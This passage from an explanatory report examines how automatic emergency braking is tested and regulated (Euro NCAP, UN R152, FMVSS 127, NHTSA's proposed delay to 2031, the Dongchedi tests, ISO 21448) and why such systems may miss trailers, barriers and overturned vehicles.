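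The new protocol also covers two situations from earlier crashes. Testers can park the dummy car at an angle, a little like the fire engine in Culver City, and can send it across the test car's path, as the lorry crossed in Williston, but the target is still an upright car.

European Union law requires AEB on new cars and describes its first task as detecting "obstacles and moving vehicles". In practice, carmakers get approval under UN Regulation 152, whose tests use a car, a pedestrian and a bicycle at up to 60 km/h. The system must avoid hitting a stationary car only at speeds up to about 40 km/h. A concrete block is an obstacle in the ordinary sense, but the regulation has no test with one.

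The newest American rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), will set minimum performance requirements for AEB on all new light vehicles. Its tests also use only cars and pedestrians as targets.

| Test or rule | What the car must respond to | Speed of the test car |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 pledge | Car | 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h) |
| IIHS since 2024 | Car, motorcycle, semitrailer (warning only) | Up to 43 mph (69 km/h) |
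| US NCAP, planned | Car, pedestrian | Up to 50 mph (80 km/h) |
| Euro NCAP | Car, pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist | 70 km/h set speed in the cut-out test |
| UN Regulation 152 | Car, pedestrian, cyclist | Up to 60 km/h |
| FMVSS 127 | Car, pedestrian | Up to 62 mph (100 km/h) |

None of these tests would have checked whether the cars in the Chinese cases braked for an overturned van, a concrete barrier or a hanging pole. Several of those cars were also travelling faster than any speed in the table.

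However, tests seem able to change how cars behave. Euro NCAP's cut-out test recreates the sequence that led to the Culver City crash. In a run that Auto Express watched, a Renault 5 set to 70 km/h followed a car travelling at 50 km/h until that car swerved around a dummy motorcyclist. The test engineer had warned that the Renault would first try to accelerate. It braked at 9 metres per second squared for about a second and a half and stopped five metres short of the dummy.

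Those figures imply that the car was travelling at roughly 49 km/h and was about 15 metres from the motorcyclist when it began braking, so it had hardly accelerated. The Tesla in Culver City did not brake in a similar situation at a lower speed. One successful run is little evidence that the Renault is reliable, and even less that it would brake for other objects, but a manufacturer that wants the points has to handle this situation.

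### Dummy cars and real trailers

A test car has to be able to drive through the target without damage, so the target is a foam dummy car on a low motorised platform. Its makers hide metal plates or shavings inside to imitate a real car's radar echo, and finish the outside to look like a real car on camera. The more realistic the dummy is, the more the test measures the response to an ordinary car seen from an expected direction, which is probably what the software handles best.

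In February and March 2026, Euro NCAP compared the dummy with real lorries in a programme requested by National Highways, England's road operator. The German motoring club ADAC, the Swedish Transport Administration and the IIHS supported the wider campaign, which also included crash tests. All the cars in the braking trials had a camera and a radar.

The tested systems detected the dummy car every time, but Euro NCAP (2026) reports that the detection rate "fell in several cases" with real vehicles. These included curtain-sided trailers, skeletal trailers (open frames that carry shipping containers) and impact protection vehicles, which shield road crews and resemble the vehicle that the Hyptec car hit in China.

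Euro NCAP gives no models, speeds or numbers of failures for these trials, so readers cannot tell whether one car missed trailers often or many cars missed them occasionally. It does report a clear divide between the latest systems and older ones. National Highways' *HGV crash testing* likewise attributes the inconsistent detection to older systems, and adds that emergency braking did not always activate.

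In *Shocking footage shows UK lorry trailer safety standards 'not fit for purpose'*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, Passingham reports one explanation from Euro NCAP, which said that systems from the mid- to late 2010s had been trained on conventional lorry bodies. A skeletal trailer has no high sides or rear doors, and a camera can see the road through the gaps in its frame. Detection was particularly poor when a trailer blocked only part of the lane.

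This is what one would expect from a closed-set detector, and it is better evidence than most of the Chinese cases because the same cars were tested on a track against both kinds of target. But the cause could also be the radar signal, since an open frame may return a weaker or more scattered echo than the back of a van. Euro NCAP has not published the sensor data needed to distinguish between the two explanations.

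Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP exposes fatal flaws in trailer underrun safety* concludes that passing laboratory tests doesn't guarantee the same performance on real roads. Even if a car stops for a test dummy in 20 runs out of 20, its true failure rate with that dummy could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. No such limit can be calculated for trailers, because nobody has sampled the car's response to them.

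Drivers pass lorry trailers every day. If systems detect them less reliably than dummy cars, they will probably also have trouble detecting a van on its side. Newer systems apparently detect trailers better than older ones did, even though Euro NCAP's standard tests did not use trailers, so some makers evidently extend their systems beyond the test targets.

Euro NCAP expects it to take more than 15 years before most cars can avoid stationary trailers. It estimates that about 400 people a year die in the EU and UK when cars run into the backs of lorries. That figure includes all such crashes, even those involving cars without AEB, so it doesn't measure deaths from missed detections.

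### What FMVSS 127 asks for

FMVSS 127 is the most demanding of these rules on speed. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a lead vehicle at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. In the fastest avoidance tests, the driver also brakes, but not hard enough to avoid a collision. If the driver doesn't brake, the car must avoid the collision at up to 50 mph.

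The standard defines a lead vehicle as one that travels ahead of another car in the same lane and faces the same way. Neither a trailer across the road nor a van on its side fits that definition.

Between 62 and 90 mph, the system has to brake but does not have to prevent the crash. Braking can still make a large difference. In the NTSB's calculation, a car that brakes over the last 146 feet (45 metres) slows from 74 to about 39 mph, so it hits with little more than a quarter of its original energy. On the assumptions used earlier for the Mach-E, a car also needs about 45 metres to stop from 62 mph, so a system that only just met the avoidance requirement could slow a car from 74 mph by roughly the same amount.

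These requirements cover the two Ford crashes, which both involved an upright car ahead in the same lane at night, but they would not cover a barrier in the same place.

The standard also has two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate of the kind used to cover trenches in roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars at the same speed. AEB must not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. The steel plate is the only roadworks equipment in the standard.

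A system can fail the standard by braking for metal lying on the road, but not by ignoring a concrete barrier. The two false-activation tests are a modest requirement, and complaints about phantom braking show why regulators want them. But when a maker is unsure how to treat stationary objects of unknown class, its only legal incentive is to discard them.

### The delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years to meet its automatic emergency braking rule. The deadline would move from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for large makers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The 2029 date remains in force until the agency issues a final rule. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* treats the extension as decided, but the document it describes is a notice of proposed rulemaking.

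NHTSA's main evidence comes from preliminary US NCAP tests of 2025 model-year cars. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the automatic emergency braking systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

American carmakers certify their own vehicles and cannot legally sell any they are unable to certify. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that the present timetable could result in vehicles that carmakers cannot certify, and could affect engineering decisions they make years before a car reaches customers.

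The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents GM, Toyota, Volkswagen and other carmakers, sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule, not just delay it. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, gives the group's argument that the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology. Its head, John Bozzella, said that unless NHTSA changed the rule substantially, cars with AEB would behave unpredictably and erratically, and carmakers might withdraw some models. The court has kept the case on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule.

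SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that NHTSA is inviting comments and data, and suggests that the agency might reconsider if automakers can show that unexpected braking creates significant risks. The field studies described earlier found few false activations, all of them brief, but the systems they tested did not have to stop from 62 mph, so the results don't show how often a system built to the new standard would brake unnecessarily.

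Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. If cars from two model years lacked the required performance, roughly 720 more people would die over those cars' lifetimes. The number would be smaller if many automakers met the standard early, as they did with parts of the 2016 pledge.

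The test results give good reason to doubt that the 2025 cars could pass, but they are weaker evidence that makers could not have caught up by 2029. They also suggest that drivers most need the improvement NHTSA wants to postpone when it is dark and they are driving at high speed, as in the two Ford crashes.

The standard doesn't mention barriers or overturned vans, so the date matters only indirectly for them. Some makers will probably have to fit better sensors to find a dark, stopped car early enough from 62 mph, and those sensors could also detect a barrier. The maker would still decide whether the software discarded the detection.

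The proposal also sets out how to check that AEB can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. The alert helps when a lens is dirty or a radar has failed. A system that discards an overturned van as background gives no alert because it has not malfunctioned.

### Rules for the whole assistance system

The rules above concern emergency braking. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver-assistance systems as a whole (it calls them "driver control assistance systems"). The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn them if they are not. Makers must declare the system's limits, and approval authorities assess the design and test the car on a track and on public roads.

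This approach can find problems that a fixed list of targets misses, because an assessor can ask how the system treats an object it cannot classify. But the maker can answer that such objects are outside the system's limits and are the driver's responsibility, in which case the rule offers little more protection than the warnings in owners' manuals.

The United States has no equivalent. The NTSB criticises an overall lack of federal guidelines on how carmakers implement partial automation and combine it with functions such as AEB.

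China is moving from voluntary to mandatory standards. In 2025 its industry ministry drafted a compulsory AEB standard for cars and light vans, to replace a voluntary one from 2021. That September it also published a draft safety standard for "combined driver assistance", the official Chinese term for Level 2 systems, planned to apply to new models from January 2027. The second draft is more relevant here because it covers the function that was steering the car in most of the Chinese crashes. That function can also be the first to detect an obstacle, as it was in Anhui.

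### The Dongchedi tests

The best-known tests of driver assistance in less orderly scenes were published in July 2025 by Dongchedi, a Chinese motoring media company. It tested 36 cars with driver assistance switched on, partly on a closed stretch of motorway. The six motorway scenarios included a stopped vehicle revealed when the car ahead changed lanes, roadworks, an accident scene at night and a dummy wild boar that crossed the road.

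No car passed all six. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best, passing five each. The Aito M9, which uses Huawei's technology, passed three, and the Xiaomi SU7 passed one. Huawei's alliance of car brands said it would not comment on the "so-called test". Other critics objected that speeds, gaps and the movements of surrounding traffic varied between runs, so the cars had not all faced the same task.

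The objection is a serious one for the ranking. With a single run per scenario, luck alone can separate two cars. If every car had an even chance of passing each scenario, the probability of passing at least five would be

P = (6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7 / 64 ≈ 11%

and about four of the 36 cars would do so by chance. The order of the cars therefore deserves little weight, and a different day might have produced a different winner.

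The failures are harder to dismiss, because a crash into a roadworks lorry shows that the car can fail in this way, even if the car before it had an easier approach. Varied conditions are also closer to real driving than a laboratory test, in which robots steer so that every run is the same. But the Dongchedi tests had too few runs to estimate a failure rate across those conditions.

### Hazards from a system that works

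ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the standard for the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a car doesn't brake for an obstacle it can't classify. It also covers foreseeable misuse by the driver. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken radar or a software crash.

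ISO 26262 covers a car that misses a van because its radar connector has corroded, while ISO 21448 covers one whose radar detects the van but filters out the echo because the van is stationary. In *ADAS体系下AEB的安全认证挑战*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the two standards as the foundation of AEB certification. They see the field shifting from fixed regulatory tests to virtual tests drawn from scenario libraries.

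ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. A van on its side is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody thinks of it. Once it is known, the developers look for the triggering condition, which here is a stationary object in a pose that the training images lack. They then change the design, for example by adding images or a lidar, or restrict where and how fast the system may operate. Finally, they test the change, estimate the remaining risk and keep watching for new cases after the car goes on sale.

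The standard sets no fixed list of objects and no pass mark for any of them. Carmakers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them. A carmaker can follow the standard and still sell a car whose AEB does not brake for barriers, if it argues convincingly that the driver will respond to them.

Testing known scenarios is laborious but manageable with a simulator. Fifty objects in six poses, under four kinds of light and four of weather, at five positions in the lane and eight speeds, make 192,000 combinations, more than any test track could run. But a simulator can test only the objects that its developers thought to include, and it reproduces radar echoes and camera images only as well as its models allow.

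Statistics offers a way to estimate what a list leaves out. Let N be the number of obstacles that a fleet has recorded and N₁ the number of kinds that it has met exactly once. The probability that the next obstacle is of a kind it has never met is then approximately

P_new ≈ N₁ / N

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds of obstacle seen only once to estimate how often new kinds will appear. If 300 kinds appear only once among 10,000 recorded obstacles, about 3% of future obstacles will be of new kinds. Kinds seen once were nearly missed, so their number indicates how many similar kinds remain unseen. More driving lowers the figure, but it doesn't reach zero as long as new kinds keep turning up. The figure also depends on how finely the developers divide the kinds, such as whether a van on its left side and one on its right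 count as the same.

Manufacturers cannot easily replace tests on a fixed list of obstacles with ordinary road driving. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes fewer than one crash into an unusual obstacle per 100 million kilometres, a manufacturer needs to record about 300 million kilometres without such a crash. A large fleet can cover that distance, but a major software change makes the earlier kilometres weaker evidence about the new version.

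Instead of using a fixed list, test organisers could collect several hundred solid objects of different shapes and materials and choose some at random for each car, without telling the maker which. If a car stopped for 45 out of 50, its true success rate over the whole collection would lie between about 78% and 97%. Makers could no longer tune a system to a few targets, and would do better to detect anything solid in the lane. The collection would also have to include harmless things, such as empty bags and steel plates, or a car could pass by braking for everything. Euro NCAP's robustness layers already vary the scene around a familiar target, but not the target itself.
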